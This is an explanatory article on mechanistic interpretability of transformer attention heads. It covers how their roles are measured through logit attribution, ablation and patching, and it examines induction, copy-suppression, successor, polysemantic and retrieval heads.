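# Attention heads whose function changes with the input

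## How an attention head works and how its role is measured

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Heads carry information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands. Many heads are named after a task they seem to perform, such as copying a name or repeating a pattern. The names come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

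A head may push a model towards the right answer on one prompt and towards a wrong answer on another, even though a name of this sort suggests a constant function. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same across prompts, but the text it processes changes. Whether these different effects count as a change of role depends on what one measures.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

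Much later work builds on the account of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each component reads from the vector at a position and adds its own vector to it, so the total at any point is the original token's vector plus everything the components have added since. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with the unembedding direction of each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since everything enters the stream by addition, it makes sense to ask how much of a logit came from a single head.

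### What one head computes

The head multiplies the residual stream at the position where the model is predicting the next token by a weight matrix to get a query. It uses another matrix to compute a key for that position and each earlier one. It cannot attend to later positions. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. More attention to one position therefore means less for the others, and the head always has to attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head without a match sometimes attends to a default token, where the vector it reads is small, so it adds little to the residual stream.

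The head also computes a value vector for each position, which holds the content it can move. It averages the value vectors according to the attention weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix:

c_h(x) = Σ_j α_hj(x) W_O,h v_hj(x)

Here x is the input text, h is the head, and j runs over the positions the head can attend to. The attention weight on position j is α_hj(x), the value vector there is v_hj(x), and W_O,h is the output matrix. The head adds the vector c_h(x) to the residual stream at the current position. W_O,h is the same for every text, but the model computes the attention weights and value vectors anew for each one. The output can therefore differ between two inputs because the head attends to different positions, or because the value vectors at the same positions are different.

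The query and key matrices make up the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends. The value and output matrices make up its OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify the division with a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which had no feed-forward layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens, and one can study what the heads write without asking why they attended there.

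The division also limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", which promotes both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the word the head attends from, so the head must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Even in a model this simple, how useful the same output is depends on the current word.

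### The readout and the signed contribution

Researchers measure a head's effect with a number called the readout, usually the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this logit difference over the probability of the right answer. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the answer already was, but it raises the logit difference by 2 either way. The difference also cancels out the effect of any component that promotes both answers equally. However, it can grow when the wrong answer's logit falls and the right answer's does not rise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately as well.

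The signed contribution of a head is the projection of what it writes on the difference between the two answers' unembedding directions:

s_h(x) = (u_A − u_B) · c_h(x)

where u_A and u_B are the directions for answers A and B. A positive number means that the head supports A over B on this input, and a negative number means that it opposes A. Researchers also call this direct logit attribution. Putting in the formula for c_h(x) splits the contribution by position, and each position then supplies its attention weight multiplied by a write strength, the projection of W_O,h v_hj(x) on the same direction.

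Suppose a head copies whatever answer it attends to, and the readout is logit(Paris) minus logit(Rome). The head puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the city in the context and the remaining 0.2 on words that don't affect the readout. Its write strength is 3 in favour of the city it attends to. If that city is Paris, the signed contribution is 0.8 × 3 = +2.4. If it is Rome, the contribution is 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4. The sign changes because a different word supplies the value vector, while the head's learned weights and attention stay the same.

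The head's contribution averages to zero over an even mix of the two contexts, although it has a sizeable effect in each. If the readout were instead defined as the logit of the city in the context minus the logit of the other city, the contribution would be +2.4 in both cases. The sign of a contribution therefore depends on the head, the input and the readout.

### What the signed contribution leaves out

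The signed contribution covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, and the usual estimate leaves out part of the effect of normalisation at the end of that path. Before computing logits, the model normalises the residual stream, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size. That size depends on every component, but the estimate treats it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for each head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of text. They computed the exact direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and rerunning the normalisation. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero.

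An error of that size should not change the ranking of heads on one input. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that the rescaling is roughly the same for all heads at a given step but varies from step to step. Comparing the size of one head's contribution on two inputs is therefore riskier, and a claim that a head's role has changed often needs that comparison.

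The direct contribution also omits what later heads and feed-forward networks do with a head's output, which they can amplify, transform or cancel. Gema and colleagues note that cancellation can give the direct contribution the opposite sign to the true causal one. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (the 2023 study of a four-layer model, GELU-4L) reports that six of the eight heads in one layer wrote in the direction opposite to a single early head's output and together erased about 90% of it. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the early head's output, most of the erasure disappeared. A signed contribution computed for the early head would include output that is mostly erased before the model produces its logits.

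### Ablation and activation patching

To capture indirect effects, researchers change a head's output while the model runs and measure how the readout changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for the rest of the model. Activation patching replaces the output with the same head's output on another input. The table shows the effect of each method on the copying head when the context contains Paris, counting direct effects only.

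| Intervention | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers | Change in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing? | −2.4 |
| Mean ablation, half the texts with Paris and half with Rome | An average that favours neither city | What happens if the head adds only what it adds on average? | −2.4 |
| Mean ablation, three quarters of the texts with Paris | An average worth +1.2 | The same, with another average | −1.2 |
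| Activation patching | The head's output when the context contains Rome | How much of the difference between the two inputs passes through this head? | −4.8 |

Activation patching is the most specific of these tools, because the second input can differ from the first in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark. Patching in outputs from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that register the language, and may not affect how the model recalls the fact.

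The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a head's output from an altered prompt into a normal run shows whether the original output was necessary for the behaviour, while putting its output from the normal run into an altered one shows whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the behaviour requires two heads at once, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but spoiling one doesn't break it, so a researcher who only spoils heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

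Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that the standard ablations remove different amounts of signal, which the experimenter doesn't control. They place every intervention on one scale, the dose λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the value forced on a component, m is the midpoint of its natural values on two opposite prompts, and Δ is its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the original. Leaving the component alone gives a dose of +1, the neutral midpoint gives 0, and a full swap gives −1. In the table, the average of +1.2 gives a dose of 0.5, so half of the signal remains. Zero ablation gives a dose of 0 in the Paris example only because the two natural values, +2.4 and −2.4, are symmetrical. In a real model, it can give almost any dose, and a different one for each pair of prompts.

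Self-repair also complicates removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the direct effects of heads on the logit in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, with the change in the logit after replacing their outputs. For many heads in later layers, the logit changed by less than the direct effect because components after them partly compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over a task when the heads that normally do it are disabled.

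Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation of self-repair, in which some later components constantly oppose the signal and removing the signal merely reduces their opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach (mostly smaller units than heads), 68 responded almost in proportion to the amount of signal. Of those, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal more strongly as it grows. The earlier *Copy Suppression* (2023) found similar evidence for heads, using a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. When three heads that copy the right name were removed, 39% of the repair came from two heads that normally work against that name. Other heads, though, had shown no large negative effect beforehand and began to contribute only after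 the removal, which looks more like backup. The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer, so it is too early to say that they explain self-repair in general. Under either explanation, a small effect from removing a head is poor evidence that the head contributed little.

### Induction heads

The best-known named heads are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer models. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat" as the next word.

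An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position that follows. The position of the first "sat" therefore contains information about the "cat" before it. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and its OV circuit raises that token's logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the head in these small models attends to the first position and does nothing.

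Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a formal definition with two conditions, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random sequences prevent ordinary word statistics from affecting the result, but they are very artificial text, and a head may behave differently on ordinary prose. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also took part in more abstract kinds of pattern completion.

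They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more preceding text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, and as medium and correlational for large models. Recent work supports a more modest version. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Zeroing the top induction head damaged copying, but zeroing the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads hurt both the prediction of later tokens and learning from a few worked examples. However, learning from worked examples suffered more when function-vector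 heads, which pass on a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, were removed.

In larger models the matching is less literal. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off at a second "Aunt". They split attention scores into interactions between features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. The heads that carried "Sally" forward responded partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what those heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

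### Three meanings of "role"

A head's "role" can mean where it attends, what it writes, or how removing it affects an outcome. The definition of an induction head includes the first two but not the third. For a head that copies a word from the prompt, all three tend to indicate the same role, which may be why papers often don't distinguish them.

When the answer is not among the words a head attends to, its attention weights do not reliably show how much it contributes to the answer. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is a person, Yuki, while the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". In their diagram, one head gives those words an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that bears on the answer. Another gives them only 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". They then tested this on retrieval heads, which find an answer in the prompt and promote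 it. They ranked the heads of six models once by what each head wrote towards the answer and once by attention alone. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads by writing cut a score for answer quality from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 by attention cut it to 0.148. But on Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 by attention did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 against 0.369 for the top 20 by writing. What a head writes directly usually predicts the effect of removing it better than attention does, but not dependably.

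Heads with similarly focused attention can also differ sharply in how much ablating them affects the model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. Two heads in its first layer had equally focused attention, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other had almost none.

Gema and colleagues also scored single heads by activation patching on two models and compared the ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that wrote most strongly towards the answer. The lists shared two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. On Gemma-3-12B, the ranking by writing included several first-layer heads that patching did not pick out. Later layers may weaken what those heads write before it reaches the output, or parallel paths may compensate when only one head is altered. The researchers could not tell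 which explanation was right, and they treat their top-ranked heads as important together without claiming that each is important alone.

All of these measurements also depend on the texts used to make them. Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role on the prompt under study, and they do not generally expect it to play only that role on a wider range of texts.

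## What it means for one head to have several functions

A head whose role differs between two texts may still have only one function. It could be carrying out two unrelated computations, but it could also be carrying out one general computation that looks different from text to text, applying the same computation to different content, or doing almost nothing on some texts. In each case, a researcher comparing two inputs will see a change in what the head attends to, what it writes or what effect it has, so each explanation needs its own test.

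| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated computations | A head promotes the next number in a list on some inputs and an acronym on others | Build a separate head for each behaviour and check that together they reproduce the original head's output |
| One general computation | A head lowers the logit of a name in one task and of a repeated token in another, by the same rule | Remove everything the head does except the rule and measure how much of its effect remains |
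| The same computation on different content | A head copies a true statement from one text and a false one from another | Keep the attention weights fixed, swap the content at the attended position, and check that the output changes as the rule predicts |
| Activity on only some inputs | An induction head responds only when at least two tokens in a row match | Remove the trigger from the input and check that the behaviour stops and that no other behaviour replaces it |

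Researchers call a head polysemantic if it carries out unrelated computations, and monosemantic if it carries out only one. The other three explanations are compatible with a monosemantic head.

### Different content and inactive heads

A head that copies whichever city the context names has one function, even though its contribution to a given city changes sign. A researcher can confirm this by keeping the attention weights from one run and patching in the value vectors from another. If the head then supports the new city as strongly as it supported the old one, it applies the same rule to both. If the attention weights also differ between the two runs, the change also involves the QK circuit, and different content doesn't fully explain it.

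In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) make a related separation without choosing a pair of inputs. They average a head's attention between each pair of token types, and the values it reads from those tokens, over a large body of text. They then use these averages to predict the head's output in a particular context. The prediction error splits into two parts, one due to unusual attention and one due to values that the context has altered.

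However, a large difference from a head's average is not evidence of a second function. An induction head can differ from its average just because the text contains a repeated pattern and most texts don't. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by this difference, heads already known for in-context learning came out near the top.

A head that finds no match often attends to a default token, which researchers call an attention sink. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, as it processed passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. Oskin counted a head as abstaining at a position if at least 90% of its attention there went to sinks. By this measure, the median head abstained at 3.8% of positions, but a quarter of the heads abstained at more than 22.6%.

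These rates depend on which tokens count as sinks. Oskin's list includes newlines, but at least one head in another model reads newlines to work out the length of a line, and a census using this list would count that work as abstention. A safer census would also check the size of the vector the head writes. Mean ablation is a poor check, because the average it inserts may change the prediction even when the head wrote almost nothing.

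Some heads share a function but respond to different triggers. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in its layer 5, numbered 5.1 and 5.5 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 5.1 specialises in longer matches. They took real passages in which the sequence "A B C" is followed later by "A B", and replaced one "A" with a random token so that only "B" still matched. The average attention from 5.1 to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the average from 5.5 was still 0.43. On random sequences, 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 for one-token matches and above 0.7 for longer ones. A researcher who tested 5.1 only on short matches could easily have missed that it was an induction head.

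### Three behaviours in the line-width head

It is harder to show that a head performs unrelated computations, because that requires ruling out a common rule that covers them. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool that displays what a head attends to and writes across a wide range of texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it on several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including an early-layer head that previous work had linked to line width. This head attends from one newline to a previous newline and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the current line's length.

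On a broader range of text, the head did two other things. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attended from the second part to the first. It also attended between the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

The head may represent tokens similarly even when they look different to a person, so the researchers also examined its queries, keys and outputs. They collected these vectors for the token pairs where the head's output was largest, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three sets.

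Two results suggest that linking split years and linking split words are separate behaviours, although in both cases the head connects the parts of something that the tokenizer broke up. First, the two cases form separate clusters. Second, when the researchers took a feature related to years and looked for the features most similar to it under the head's query and key weights, all of the closest ones were about years.

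Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not proof. Principal component analysis can separate vectors along directions that have no effect on attention, and it can miss a separation that appears only in many dimensions. A more direct test, which the researchers list as future work, would be to find weights for three new heads that each have one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head.

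Identifying a behaviour also doesn't reveal the exact rule behind it. When the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. No cut-off had been apparent from the head's attention patterns or the features behind them.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

The word "polysemantic" was already in use for neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network. With neurons, it goes together with superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units and the features have to share. Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because of what each kind of unit can write:

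neuron: a(x) w

head: W_O z(x)

Here a(x) is a single number, the neuron's activation on input x, and w is a fixed vector. For the head, z(x) is the attention-weighted average of its value vectors, and W_O is its output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, z(x) contains 64 numbers.

If a neuron responds to both years and newlines, it adds some multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream in either case, so a later component that reads only this neuron cannot distinguish them. If the model does distinguish years from newlines, other neurons must supply the information. The two features are then spread over a shared group of neurons, which is superposition by definition.

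A head can write information about years in one direction and information about newlines in another. A later component can read the first direction and ignore the second without help from any other head. In effect, the head is several smaller heads that share one set of weights.

Heads may also be in superposition, with a single behaviour spread over several heads that would not make sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They have not determined whether their line-width head involves superposition.

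The distinction between polysemanticity and superposition affects how one interprets an ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, warns that if heads exhibit superposition, ablating one will disrupt several unrelated functions at once. Ablating any polysemantic head does this, with or without superposition, because it removes everything the head writes. If the functions occupy separate directions, however, it should be possible in principle to remove one direction and leave the others alone.

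### One function on different kinds of text

The second head that Luger and colleagues studied in detail also had a narrow label. Earlier work had called it an answer-selection head because it finds the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so the method that had separated the line-width head's behaviours did not help here.

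The features that drive the head's attention depend on the task. On a multiple-choice question, the head matches a feature for being about to give an answer with a feature for the correct answer. In sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers, it matches entirely different features, but the pattern is similar. When the model is about to produce some content, the head attends to matching content that the model has marked as relevant. Its OV circuit then copies that content, whatever the text.

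If different features activate on each kind of text, the head could still have many functions that happen to resemble one another. The researchers looked at how the head's key weights transform the feature for a correct answer. Other features for relevant content were almost at right angles to this feature in the residual stream, but after the transformation they all pointed in nearly the same direction. The key weights therefore produce similar keys for content that the rest of the model represents separately, as one would expect of a general function.

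The researchers' "best guess" is that the head is monosemantic, though they "aren't fully convinced". They checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text. "Relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

Another of their heads shows that even a precise description may cover only part of what a head does. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in a particular country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this rule, and some had nothing to do with places. The researchers concluded that they had found one mechanism, not a full account of the head.

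### Copy suppression

The best evidence that one rule can produce apparently separate roles comes from GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) examines head 10.7, which seemed to hurt the model's predictions in two tasks. When a sentence introduces John and Mary and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the head lowers the logit of "John", the right answer. On repeated random sequences, it lowers the logit of the token that would continue the pattern, the opposite of what an induction head does. Earlier researchers had described these two behaviors, name suppression and anti-induction, as separate phenomena.

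Under the proposed rule, when components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

On ordinary text, the rule reduces the model's errors by discouraging needless repetition. In the name task and on repeated sequences, the right answer is itself a repetition, so the rule lowers its logit. In the name task, the reduction is usually too small to change the model's answer.

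The researchers first looked for the rule in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. The QK circuit also had the expected form, since using the direction for predicting a token as the query made that token the best match in 95.7% of cases.

They then removed everything from the head except the rule. At each position they kept what it wrote from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They measured the result as

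effect explained = 1 − D_rule / D_mean

where D_mean is how far the model's predictions move, on average, when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect, and D_rule is how far they move when only the rule remains. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A value of 100% would mean that the rule reproduces the head's effect exactly. On ordinary web text, the result was 76.9%. Among the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

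This evidence for a single function is much stronger than any for the answer-selection head, because the rule is explicit and the test covers general text. About 23% of the effect is still unexplained. That part may come from imperfections in the test, or from a rarer function that barely affects an average over many texts. *Copy Suppression* also doesn't explain exactly when the rule takes effect or how strongly.

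The result holds only partly in other models. Across several model families, heads that suppressed names also tended to suppress repeated patterns. But larger models had weaker copy-suppression heads, and a comparison that included two Llama-2 models found some heads that showed only one of the two behaviours. Behaviours that come from a single rule in GPT-2 Small may therefore be separate functions in other models.

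### Successor heads

A head can combine a general rule with unrelated behaviour. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that promote the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "3" after "2". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and looked most closely at head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B.

Their tests covered eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. To find out whether these share a representation, they tried to split each token's vector into two parts, one for its position in a sequence and one for the kind of sequence. "February" would then be "second" plus "month". When they combined the position from one token with the kind from another, the result always corresponded to the right token on pairs held back for testing. The split also worked for Roman numerals, which they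 had not used to learn it, except for I, V and X, which can also be letters.

They also changed positions directly. They subtracted a feature for numbers ending in 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added one for numbers ending in 7, and the head promoted "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, these edits worked for 89% of numbers in the twenties but only 53% of months, and they failed on days and letters. A shared rule therefore seems to explain a good part of the counting, but not all of it.

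Gould and colleagues then measured what the head does in ordinary text, using 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They looked for places where the head's direct effect improved the prediction of the next token. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. Other cases involved completing acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (", copying a word from the context, or promoting an item further along a sequence than the next one. Another 28.7% fit none of these categories.

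The last of the named behaviours may not be a separate function. The head's weights favour all later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so promoting "third" after "first" could be an imprecise form of succession. Acronyms are more likely to involve an unrelated computation, since taking a word's initial has little to do with counting. But the researchers identified the behaviours from what the head attended to and which token came next. They did not show that the head keeps these behaviours separate internally, as the clusters suggest the line-width head does.

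### How common several functions are

The most often repeated estimate comes from Kissane and colleagues, who examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the heads' combined output as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature often draws on several heads, so they calculated each head's share from how much of the feature's direction lay in that head's part of the output. For each head, they then read the texts that activated the ten features with the highest shares.

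For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The researchers considered these heads candidates for having a single task and concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. They checked one of the others, head 10.2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completed web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing 10.2 increased the model's error more than removing any other head in the layer.

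This confirms that one head matters for two dissimilar tasks, but it doesn't validate the figure for the other 129 heads. The estimate could be too high, because a general function may show up as ten features that don't look related. Luger and colleagues point out that dictionaries of this kind split behaviours such as copying and succession into many features, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns at a different level of abstraction. The estimate could also be too low, since a head with ten related features may also do something that those features don't capture, and the researchers say their method cannot prove that a head is monosemantic. The 90% figure is best read as the share of heads whose main outputs looked varied to the people who inspected them.

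A survey based on weights gives lower numbers, though it counts something else. Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced MAPS, a method that doesn't run the model, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. It multiplies the embedding matrix, the head's value and output weights, and the unembedding matrix to get a table of token pairs. Each entry estimates how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. For each of 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, they calculated the share of known pairs in which the right token was among the head's top-scoring outputs, usually the top 10 (25 in Llama models). They counted the head as implementing the relation if the share reached 15%.

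The relations fall into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation implemented relations from more than one category. The figure was 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in the Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The relations do have causal significance. Removing the heads that scored highest for country to capital in Pythia-12B reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero but hardly changed performance on other tasks. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. But the 15% threshold means that a head can count as having two functions even if it gets most pairs wrong for both. MAPS also can't detect functions outside its list, functions that depend on position, or many of those in early layers, whose outputs often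 don't correspond to words. It would probably miss the line-width head's newline behaviour for this last reason.

MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit, so it shows what a head could write but not when it writes it. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's score for turning a word into its last letter and what the head wrote was 0.67 when it could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when it could attend normally to the surrounding text. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch operations depending on the context. The correlation would also drop if a head performed the same operation but attended to a different word or to a sink.

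It is still unclear whether larger models have more polysemantic heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, but the MAPS figures generally fall as models grow. Elhelo and Geva note that the low figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model may be due to the way Llama models share keys and values among groups of heads. The figures may also fall because a fixed list of 20 relations misses more of what a larger model does.

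### Mixed attention and its limits as evidence

Oskin surveyed where the heads in Mistral-7B attend rather than what they output. At each of 102,400 positions, the survey divided each head's attention, excluding attention to sinks, among twelve operations. Most are defined by distance, such as attending to the previous token or to tokens 17 to 64 places back. Others include attending to an earlier occurrence of the current token or to the start of a sentence. For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of this attention. Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse and one as nearly pure, and concluded that every head performs several operations at once.

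A head's purity score depends heavily on how its operations are categorized. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure by this measure, all of them local. The heads themselves had not changed, so a low score can't by itself show that a head has several functions.

A copy suppression head, for example, attends to an earlier appearance of whatever token the model is about to predict. Depending on the text, that token may be three, thirty or several hundred places back. Classifying heads by how far back they attend would split this single rule into several operations and label the head as mixed.

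The opposite error is also possible. In the line-width head, attention from "776" to "1" and from "ability" to "interpret" both go to the previous token, so the census would count them as one operation even though the head's internal vectors form two clusters.

Tokens can also be misleading because earlier heads have added information to their positions. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head that singled out foreign cities attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", which looks like noise or a second function. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had added information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, it mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27. This resembled the head's behavior in the city sentences,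 where it links a place to something from a different country.

Labels based on attention may also overlap. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model, and noted that grammatically connected words are often close together. A head that attends to a verb's subject may therefore be labeled both grammatical and local, although it does one thing. Pande and colleagues also found that a few unusual sentences can raise a head's average score enough for it to be assigned a role. One head's average preference for a certain kind of token exceeded their threshold, but its scores varied so much between sentences that the preference was not statistically significant.

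A head that helps with several relations may still have only one function. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) examines translations that depend on an earlier sentence, such as the choice of a pronoun's gender. It distinguishes whether a head attends to a relation, whether the task needs the head when it does so, and whether making the head attend more to the relation improves performance. To test the last of these, the researchers raised a head's attention to a chosen word to 0.99. A head's usual average attention to a relation did not reliably indicate its effect on performance. Some heads, which the researchers call general-purpose, improved the translation when directed to several relations. These heads may have several functions, but a head that simply copies information from wherever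 it attends could give the same result.

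## How the same copying heads can retrieve an answer or repeat an error

A head that copies from wherever it attends will promote a wrong answer if the passage it attends to is false, out of date or irrelevant. Most reports of heads that cause errors describe something like this, not a separate harmful function. However, researchers have usually studied useful and harmful copying in different experiments, and only a few have studied the same heads in both.

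### Retrieval heads and their score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term "retrieval head". They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model generates that same token next. The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which the head gets credit:

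retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. They say that less than 5% of heads qualified, although their detailed figures range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero on every test. The pattern held in the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, and models that had been trained further used largely the same retrieval heads as the originals.

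Some heads copied only in certain contexts. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded to particular parts of a needle. One needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Some heads copied the whole sentence, but others copied only the words about the sandwich or only the words about the park.

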